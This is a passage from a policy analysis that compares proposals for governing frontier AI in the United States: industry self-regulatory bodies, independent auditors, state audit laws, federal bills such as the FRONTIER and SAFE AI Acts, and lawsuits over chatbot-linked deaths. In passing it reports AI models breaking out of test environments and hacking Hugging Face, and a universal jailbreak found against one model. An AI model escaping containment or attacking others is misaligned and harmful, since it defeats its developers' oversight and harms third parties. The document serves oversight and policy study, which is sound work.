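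They disagree about who should set the threshold. Hassabis would leave it to the standards body, and Google to either the body or the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Thomas would leave it to the supervising agency, because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. Hoefer agrees that members should not control it. Thomas and Hoefer are right, because the threshold determines which rivals bear the costs of compliance and which companies get a vote on the rules, and a body whose members include the largest developers is poorly placed to decide either.

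In April Thomas wanted every member to have a seat on the board. By July he preferred to have members elect the industry governors, so that no company could count on a seat. Independent governors, with no material business ties to any member, would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from each group of governors. Hassabis wants leading technical experts on the board, but Thomas would look for people with judgement and political skill, more like activist investors than professors.

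The board matters so much to him because of *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court decision that leads Gadinis to expect any federal AI agency to do what the president wants. The president could not dismiss the governors of a private body, and under Thomas's plan only the board itself could remove them. This would give the body some independence, but less than he implies. The supervising agency would still answer to the president, and it would approve the body's rules and budget and could veto new governors. Through that agency, a hostile White House could probably stop the board from doing much.

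Thomas also worries about the opposite failure, in which the industry writes one weak set of rules and stops. The agency could therefore demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. He expects members to push for enforcement because each company would want its rivals examined. But the body would have only about a dozen members, and they might just as easily learn not to push for enforcement against each other.

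He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. Employing 300 of them would cost $300 million a year, a large but not absurd sum that is slightly less than a quarter of FINRA's budget. In April he proposed fees on AI developers to raise the money. In July he proposed charging companies that sell computing power instead, with upper and lower limits set in the statute. Those companies would pass the charge on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share, and the charge would also cover foreign models running on American computers. However, Google both sells computing power and trains frontier models, so the levy would not fully separate the body's income from its members.

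Thomas sees problems with every agency that might supervise the body. The SEC knows how to oversee private regulators but cannot judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and it lacks the facilities for classified work. The Treasury has too little technical expertise, and the Energy Department would see everything as an energy question. In April he favored a new agency, but that could take years to set up. He now prefers to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models. He would keep its model testers in Commerce but separate them from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator. This seems the most sensible option, although he admits that Commerce tends to take the industry's side.

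### Foreign and open-weight models

Rules that bind only American developers could put them at a disadvantage, as David Sacks complained when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Hassabis says his framework could cover frontier-class models from any country. In Thomas's more detailed version, foreign developers would have to meet the body's rules but would have no vote on them. He argues that they could not join anyway, because foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances that sensitive cyber and biological tests require, and because Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules.

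If a foreign company keeps its model on its own servers or a cloud provider's, the law would bar cloud hosts and resellers from offering the model to American customers until the body had certified the version they used.

Open-weight models are harder to supervise because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Their developers have no reason to cooperate with an American examiner. Thomas proposes that the supervising agency test these models at public expense and keep a register of those that pass. A business could deploy only a registered model, and would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards.

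Thomas admits that no scheme can fully solve this problem and that a determined user will get hold of a foreign model anyway, but he argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. That may be true of ordinary accidents, but the cyber and biological tests exist because of criminals and terrorists, who will not check whether a model is registered before downloading it. Certification keeps the best closed models out of their reach but does very little about open ones. The system's value therefore depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which no American regulator controls.

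In the long run, Google and Thomas hope that countries will each test their own companies' models and accept one another's results.

### Why not an ordinary agency?

Congress could give a government agency most of the same advantages. It could exempt the agency from federal pay scales, fund it through charges on the industry, let it change rules quickly, and put industry experts on its technical committees. Thomas accepts this in theory but argues that, in practice, Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year and has never given a direct regulator this whole set of powers. It has repeatedly given such powers to supervised private bodies in finance, electricity and horse racing.

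This is a reasonable prediction about Congress but a weaker argument for the design, because a compulsory industry body would also need a new statute, with a levy, an antitrust exemption and a new supervising agency. A Congress willing to pass that statute might also be willing to pay some engineers well. Thomas's point about the president's power to dismiss officials is harder to answer, since changing pay rules would not protect an agency's leaders from dismissal.

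### The critics

Some critics reject the FINRA model outright. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, which a later section discusses. Hoefer supports the idea conditionally. He would not let a private body make the final decision on whether a company may release an AI model, and he wants the law to expire after five years unless Congress renews it.

He mainly fears that member firms would capture an AI body, because it might begin with a handful of them, while FINRA has more than 3,200. Thomas replies that a handful is easier to watch, and that no frontier developer could hide the way Bernard Madoff hid his fraud among thousands of brokers. Both points are fair. With so few members, a single company would find it harder to deceive the regulator, but the companies could more easily pressure it together.

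Others object to what the body would leave out. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Google is proposing rules while also helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that people would trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear, while nobody examines the effects on jobs or privacy. They add that foreign governments will hesitate to accept certificates from an industry-funded American body.

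Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology on AI. They and Kat Duffy call a FINRA-style body a potentially reasonable answer to a real problem, but they raise several concerns. They compare industry funding to the way bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They also point out that FINRA has never had to handle secrets like those this body would hold. With early access to every frontier model, it would be among the most valuable espionage targets in the world, and its own findings might need to be classified. They want rules for classified findings in place before the body produces any, and they want developers to commit money and access together for several years so that no company can quietly withdraw either.

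Their most damaging objection is that there is no settled science of testing frontier models yet. Models outgrow benchmarks, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a developer may change a system the week after it is certified. This is most serious for Hassabis's plan, which would eventually make release depend on passing the tests. It is less serious for Google's slower plan, which starts with procedures, but in the meantime that plan lets a developer release a dangerous model on its own assurance of safety. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single set of scores, and would say openly that early results are provisional.

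They would also split the work that the other proposals give to one body. Funding for writing the standards would come only from outside the industry. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, would test the models.

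## The case for independent standards and several auditors

Stavros Gadinis thinks AI companies have already built most of what a regulator would ask of them. Gadinis gives examples that predate any legal duty. DeepMind consulted more than thirty outside experts before it released AlphaFold, its model for predicting protein shapes. Microsoft has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. The major developers publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities that would stop a launch, and system cards, which describe where each model fails.

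He complains that no independent party checks whether the companies followed these procedures. He therefore calls for a written standard and a corps of auditors, with no federal official in charge.

### The accounting precedent

Gadinis argues that accounting solved the same problem in stages. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards. It operated as a club for about 25 years, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 it became a board separate from the industry that funded it. Members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and took their pay from a separate foundation they had no say in running. Since 2009 securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, have sat on a monitoring board that can veto appointments but has no power over the standards themselves.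 More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the international board's standards. American companies follow the rules of a similar domestic board.

AI developers and safety researchers could found a standards board without waiting for Congress. Governments would refuse to rely on its standards until the developers gave up control of it, and would then get a veto over its members. A president could use that veto to keep out people he disliked, but not to rewrite a testing rule the week before a launch. The supervising agency in Mark Thomas's design would have much more power, since it approves the rules and the budget.

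The precedent depends heavily on government, though. The London club reformed because the SEC could withhold something the club wanted, and American companies publish audited accounts because securities law makes them. No federal law requires an audit of a frontier developer, so a new AI board would start with much less leverage. The accountants also took 28 years to separate the board from its funders, which would be far too slow for AI. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), an earlier proposal that also drew on accounting, would make a board responsible for updating audit methods as the technology changes.

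### Arthur Andersen

Companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to overlook problems. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* answers that auditors risk their reputations every time they sign off on an audit. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed as a result.

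Andersen is better evidence against relying on reputation to discipline auditors. It was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, with as much reputation to lose as any, and it approved Enron's accounts anyway. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and slightly more for consulting and other work, so a partner who challenged the accounts would have risked both fees. Andersen's collapse did nothing for the Enron shareholders and employees who had already lost their money.

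Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor (managers often did this before), and the audit firm must replace the lead partner after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules.

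These reforms removed the worst conflict of interest, but clients still pay their auditors. Accounting already had written standards and outside auditors when Enron failed, and Congress decided that someone with legal power had to oversee the auditors too. Anyone who copies the model for AI should probably include that oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and sees a "giant loophole" in the September accord between the White House and six AI companies. The question is a good one, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance.

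Auditors' dependence on their clients could be a worse problem in AI than in accounting. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive losing one. An auditor that specialises in frontier developers might have six or seven possible clients, and may have to close if it offends two of them. In a forum discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter raised this problem for people who assess AI risks. A member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed that it was concerning but said that Redwood could survive if developers cut off official relations.

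One remedy is to stop developers from choosing who examines them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by assessors they have selected. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and provide funding. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to developers, an evaluator would have little to gain from a flattering report. Sarbanes-Oxley did not create a system for assigning auditors to companies.

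### What a test can establish

Accountants dispute estimates, such as the value of a brand, but they all measure in money and can check a cash balance with the bank. Model safety has no common unit of measurement. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, supports outside assessment because it could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it calls reliable evaluations "notoriously difficult" to construct and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. Assessors also have trouble predicting how people will use or misuse a system after its release.

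Evaluators get more access than they used to. According to Gadinis, the independent evaluator METR had access for a month this spring to unreleased models at four developers at once. Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) and published the result.

However, access alone is not enough. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) asks how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised to give evaluators access. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

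Testing can prove that a model is unsafe much more easily than it can prove that the model is safe. One successful jailbreak shows that the safeguards can fail. But if a model gives up attack code once in every 100 attempts, on average, testers who make 100 separate attempts will get none more than a third of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A criminal who made 1,000 attempts on the same model would almost certainly succeed. This calculation is generous because it assumes that the criminal has no better ideas than the testers.

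More attempts would improve the statistics but would not cover attack methods nobody has thought of yet. Current tests therefore cannot support a certificate that a model "is safe", though they can support a less reassuring one stating that it withstood a specified set of attacks on a specified date.

Auditors can do better if they check the developer's conduct, which is mainly what Gadinis has in mind. Suppose a framework promises that no model above a certain biological-risk score will go on sale until extra safeguards are working. An auditor can find out when the test finished, what the score was, who approved the release and whether the safeguards were running by then. This is close to ordinary auditing and requires no breakthrough in the science of testing, but it does depend on records from the time of the decision. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't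 applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without such records.

But a developer with a weak framework could pass such an audit every year. The auditor would have shown that the company kept its commitments, and customers might reasonably but wrongly conclude that its models were safe. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Miranda Bogen, who works on AI governance at CDT and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, says outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She wants audits that can change what a company does. For an audit of conduct to do that, its standard must be strict enough that some companies would fail,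 and failing must have consequences.

### Cato's plan for several bodies

The Cato Institute also wants to divide the work, but for a different reason. In a 2026 article, it argues against giving one private organisation control over standards, investigations, hearings and punishments. It says such a body could decide which companies may compete, so the government would have to supervise it closely, and over time it would effectively become a federal agency.

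Under Cato's plan, Congress would charter several private evaluation bodies, each answering to an agency with existing expertise in its field. A body for hacking risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, would give the agencies a common technical baseline, define which models count as frontier, and set a minimum level of testing for every body.

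Who holds each power would depend on how much its use could hurt a developer. Private bodies would do research, write standards, test models and audit companies. They might also issue provisional certificates or recommend repairs under published criteria. A federal agency would either make any decision to fine a developer, force it to disclose information or suspend a release, or promptly review the decision before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for that review and decide whether a developer could deploy the model with interim safeguards while it appealed. The deadlines would improve on Thomas's appeals process, which has none.

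The division by subject is less convincing for frontier models. Cato says it would spare a model built for one purpose from irrelevant tests, but a frontier model can write attack code and answer questions about pathogens, so its developer would have to deal with several bodies and several agencies. Cato also counts loss of control among the risks but doesn't say which agency would handle it, and a model that tried to escape its developer's control wouldn't clearly fall under either of the agencies Cato names.

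Cato itself warns that developers might choose whichever evaluator seemed most lenient, and that evaluators might weaken their standards to attract them. It suggests having evaluators audit one another, publishing figures on their performance, and holding them all to a common federal minimum. The minimum would limit how far standards could fall, but competing evaluators might all sink to it. In that case CAISI's minimum would be the real standard. Because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, the most important decision would return to officials who answer to the president, which is what Gadinis hoped to avoid.

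His plan partly addresses this problem, because one independent board would write the standard for everyone. But developers could still look for an auditor who interpreted it leniently.

### What the states have enacted

Three states passed laws on outside AI auditors in 2026, and they differ a great deal in what they require.

| Law | Who must do something | Standard | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
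| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year | The act's own duties, including compliance with the developer's safety framework | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check AI controls needed to comply with state law must register | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general; no set fine |
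| California SB 813 | A state agency must write criteria for approving expert auditors; no developer has to hire one | Still to come | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Suspension or loss of an auditor's approved status |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission must study the idea | None | Study due 1 November 2026 | None |

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2027 these companies must also file an annual disclosure statement, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day they are late.

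The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee must not depend on its findings. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

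The act's weak point is the standard that auditors apply. Each developer must write a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds and responds when a model crosses them, but the act does not set the thresholds, so the auditor mostly checks the company against its own promises. The act also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accounts but not yet for the safety of frontier models. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company covered. An audit cannot stop a release, but it could embarrass a developer and would give prosecutors a signed account of what the company had failed to do.

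California regulated the auditors first. The governor had only signed the law when Gadinis wrote in September that the state had registered its inspectors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the state until January 2029 to open the register, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without being on it. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Their reports must list what they could not examine, which should show the client and any regulator who later reads the report where access was limited.

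An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. Legislators weakened this safeguard so that it applies only during the audit. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report to impress a client, then apply for a job there the following week. Unlike the accounting oversight board, the California agency has no duty to inspect auditors regularly, though it may investigate complaints.

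The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the audit bill as premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. Gadinis supports audits but agrees that these standards are missing.

A June version of California's SB 813, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission to publish standards for auditors to apply, setting both a legal minimum and a more demanding safety level. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission. Instead, a state agency will consult working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, and write criteria for "independent verification organizations". Each applicant will propose its own benchmarks and methods, so two approved auditors could examine the same model in quite different ways. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early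 draft also offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits, which legislators later removed.

California will therefore regulate auditors without requiring a developer to hire one, and Illinois will require developers to hire auditors without registering them.

Virginia has only ordered a study. Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist. If the commission recommends a system of independent auditors, it must also consider whether the state should license them. Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) budgets $25,000 for the study, enough to pay for about nine days of an AI engineer's time at the salary Thomas estimates. The Transparency Coalition expects that legislators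 could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

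## The case for rules set by government

Under the Illinois law, an auditor will mostly check whether a developer kept promises it wrote itself. Advocates of government regulation want public officials to write the requirements and have the power to stop a model that fails them.

In a letter to the leaders of the Senate on 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals asked Congress to have "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, to make independent audits compulsory, and to leave states free to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, signed and published the letter. The other signatories range from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

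### The argument

The case for government rules begins with a conflict of interest. A developer earns money by releasing a model, while much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. If the developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, it profits from risks it accepts on other people's behalf. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman from California, states the general rule in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." That isn't quite true of American law, since stockbrokers largely police themselves through FINRA, though they do so under a government agency that can rewrite their rules.

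Government rules could also require companies to disclose incidents. The signatories complain that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models", and that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They don't name the incidents. A sceptic could fairly ask for a list, but outsiders cannot compile a complete one unless companies have to report.

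Finally, government can compel developers to comply. METR and other evaluators can test unreleased models only because developers allow it, and a developer can stop inviting an evaluator it finds inconvenient. If the company ignores a bad result, the evaluator can only complain. A statute could empower an official to demand the company's records and block the release.

This is a good argument against voluntary schemes, but it does not rule out Mark Thomas's industry body, which Congress would give the same powers. The disagreement with Thomas is about who drafts the rules. He would let the industry's experts write them and have officials correct the weak ones. Advocates of government rules want officials to write them from the start, so that safety doesn't depend on an agency noticing a weak rule in time.

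Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a plan of this kind on 7 October. Under the plan, described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write measurable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and agents that escape their test environments. No covered model could go on sale until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. That amounts to a licence, although somebody other than NIST would have to enforce it. A week later Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican, pressed the administration to require federal standards and independent testing, as Johnson reported in *Senators press Trump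 admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, shows in detail how such a system might operate. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months seeking a Democrat to join him on a bill that displaced state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed their June draft. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill with stronger auditing. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had had concerns about the draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases.

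The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. The act would place more duties on larger developers, and each tier in this table also carries the duties of the tiers above it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
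| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

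The largest companies would therefore have both outside auditors, who check whether a company followed its framework, and outside evaluators, who judge whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit mostly leaves out that second question.

Developers would choose their own evaluators from organisations that the under secretary had licensed and found to be independent of the AI industry. The under secretary could order extra assessments at any time. An evaluator would lose its licence if it verified models that turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. This gives evaluators a strong reason not to favour their clients. Lawsuits by victims would add very little pressure, because the bill protects licensed evaluators from nearly all suits over catastrophes. Plaintiffs in cases of death or serious injury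 would have to prove willful misconduct.

Evaluators apply a loose test. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. An evaluator who thought a model might cure several cancers could therefore accept substantial catastrophic risk. Each applicant for a licence also proposes its own benchmarks and methods, as under California's SB 813.

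Suppose a very large developer is testing a model internally when the model breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked Hugging Face. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer must report this loss of control to the under secretary within 72 hours. If the evaluator decides that its earlier approval no longer holds, it must file a new report within seven days listing the corrections it wants. The developer then has seven days to say in writing what it will do, and the evaluator has another seven days to judge whether that is enough.

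A developer that does not answer faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no specific penalty for a developer that answers but refuses to make the corrections, although the under secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory.

Only the secretary of commerce could order a halt, and only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable danger that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, then for 90 days at a time. Each renewal would require a new finding. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for ten years. The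 Hugging Face breach would have been reportable, but it would probably not have justified a halt unless officials expected something much worse.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not cite such a risk to repeat what it did to Anthropic in June, but it might still be able to do so by citing another reason, such as espionage.

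### The November bills

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revision keeps private evaluators but no longer displaces stronger state laws. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the current bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. It therefore does not meet the main demand of the September letter's signatories. The July version also lets developers choose their own danger thresholds, within minimum requirements that officials set for the framework.

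The SAFE AI Act comes much closer. Jacobs published an outline with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, on the same day as Trahan's summary. In their press release, they promised compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. The discussion draft followed on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Under the draft, government evaluators would test models inside the companies before anyone used them, even internally, so developers could not shop for a lenient examiner. Models would have to meet official standards, and the secretary of commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

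The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so its sponsors evidently want lawsuits as well as regulation. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Maloy describes the bill as adding "an outside set of eyes", which understates CAISI's power to slow the industry down.

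| Bill | Who tests the models | When officials can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed evaluators that developers choose | Imminent catastrophic risk | Referred to House committees on 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private evaluators | When it is dangerous | Published by Trahan, without Obernolte |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | When it is unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
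| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Private evaluators | Release always needs approval | New Senate bill |

The July bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

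### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules for itself and its competitors. It asked for common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports, monitoring for misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend), and mandatory testing before deployment. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that on 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the company's first support for a federal audit requirement.

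OpenAI asked for stronger rules on testing before release than the July bill contains, since the bill does not require developers to pass a test before releasing a model. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's June blueprint depended on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. Supporting such requirements commits a company to little until someone knows how to apply them.

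Anthropic reportedly favours a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies new types of aircraft before airlines can fly them. The draft bill the company gave lawmakers is much weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which the company published in June. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An aircraft maker has to show that its plane is safe, but under the draft officials could block a model only if they showed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

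Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. The second criticism also partly applies to the July FRONTIER Act, which uses the same casualty and damage figures and rules out other powers. But it covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons, and requires the largest developers to answer their evaluators long before a disaster is imminent.

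### Politics, delay and expertise

Stavros Gadinis expects any federal AI agency to do what the president wants. As a safeguard, the July bill would require the secretary to justify a final order in writing, publish it and notify Congress within three days, and would let the developer challenge it in federal court. But courts could review the provisional order that comes first only on constitutional grounds, so a company the White House disliked could lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. The secretary could also overrule the under secretary, who is supposed to be the expert.

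Advocates of government rules should worry at least as much about a secretary who does nothing, because the July bill lets the secretary halt a dangerous model but doesn't require it. State attorneys general who opted in could sue developers that failed to report or to cooperate with evaluators, but they could not order a halt.

Government rules also take time. Officials would have 180 days to write the July bill's main regulations. Once the first evaluator was licensed, very large developers would have a year to hire one. Even if everyone met the deadlines, the first compulsory assessment might come 18 months after the bill became law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect after 18 months. The emergency powers in both bills would take effect much sooner. The July bill also leaves test methods to the evaluators, who can change them faster than officials can change a regulation and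 lose their licences if their methods become obsolete.

It handles the computing threshold less well. The under secretary could raise the threshold above 10^26 operations but not lower it. If more efficient training made smaller models dangerous, officials would need Congress to lower it.

Expertise is the hardest of these problems. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. At the salaries Thomas expects, that would pay for 100 engineers and no computers. He budgets for three times as many engineers at an industry body. The July FRONTIER Act would rely on private evaluators instead, with expert panels to advise on their licences. But the duty to hire an evaluator would start only once the under secretary had licensed one with room for a client, so it would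 never start if no applicant were good enough. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there are enough evaluators and whether they are independent.

The SAFE AI Act is more exposed to this shortage because the government would have to find the testers itself. It would need enough of them to work inside every frontier developer, and it would compete for them with the companies they would examine.

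## What tort law can and cannot reach

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Today a person hurt by a frontier model has to sue under older rules, which judges developed for trains, drugs and cars. Some families have used those rules to get past the first stage of a lawsuit and then reach a settlement. No American jury appears to have found a frontier developer liable for a death or injury, and the suits so far mostly concern losses of a size courts are used to.

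### The injury cases

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and sometimes therapists. He became attached to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and he killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, which she said had supplied much of the technology. In May 2025, a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go forward (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*). Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, the judge assumed Garcia's allegations were true and decided only whether they would add up to a legal claim.

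In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and other families' suits, before any jury had decided whether the app caused Sewell's death. The terms are secret and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case.

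Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for negligence and product liability. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that he broke its terms of use and that the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times. Judges have since grouped many similar California suits into one coordinated proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that helped file four more suits in October, expects those to join the proceeding.

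The largest group of cases concerns Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her account the previous June over conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police, and a second account stayed active. Seven families sued in California. In September staff and students who had been at the school brought 30 more suits (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier said the new suits came because OpenAI had walked out of mediation. The province then sued too (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

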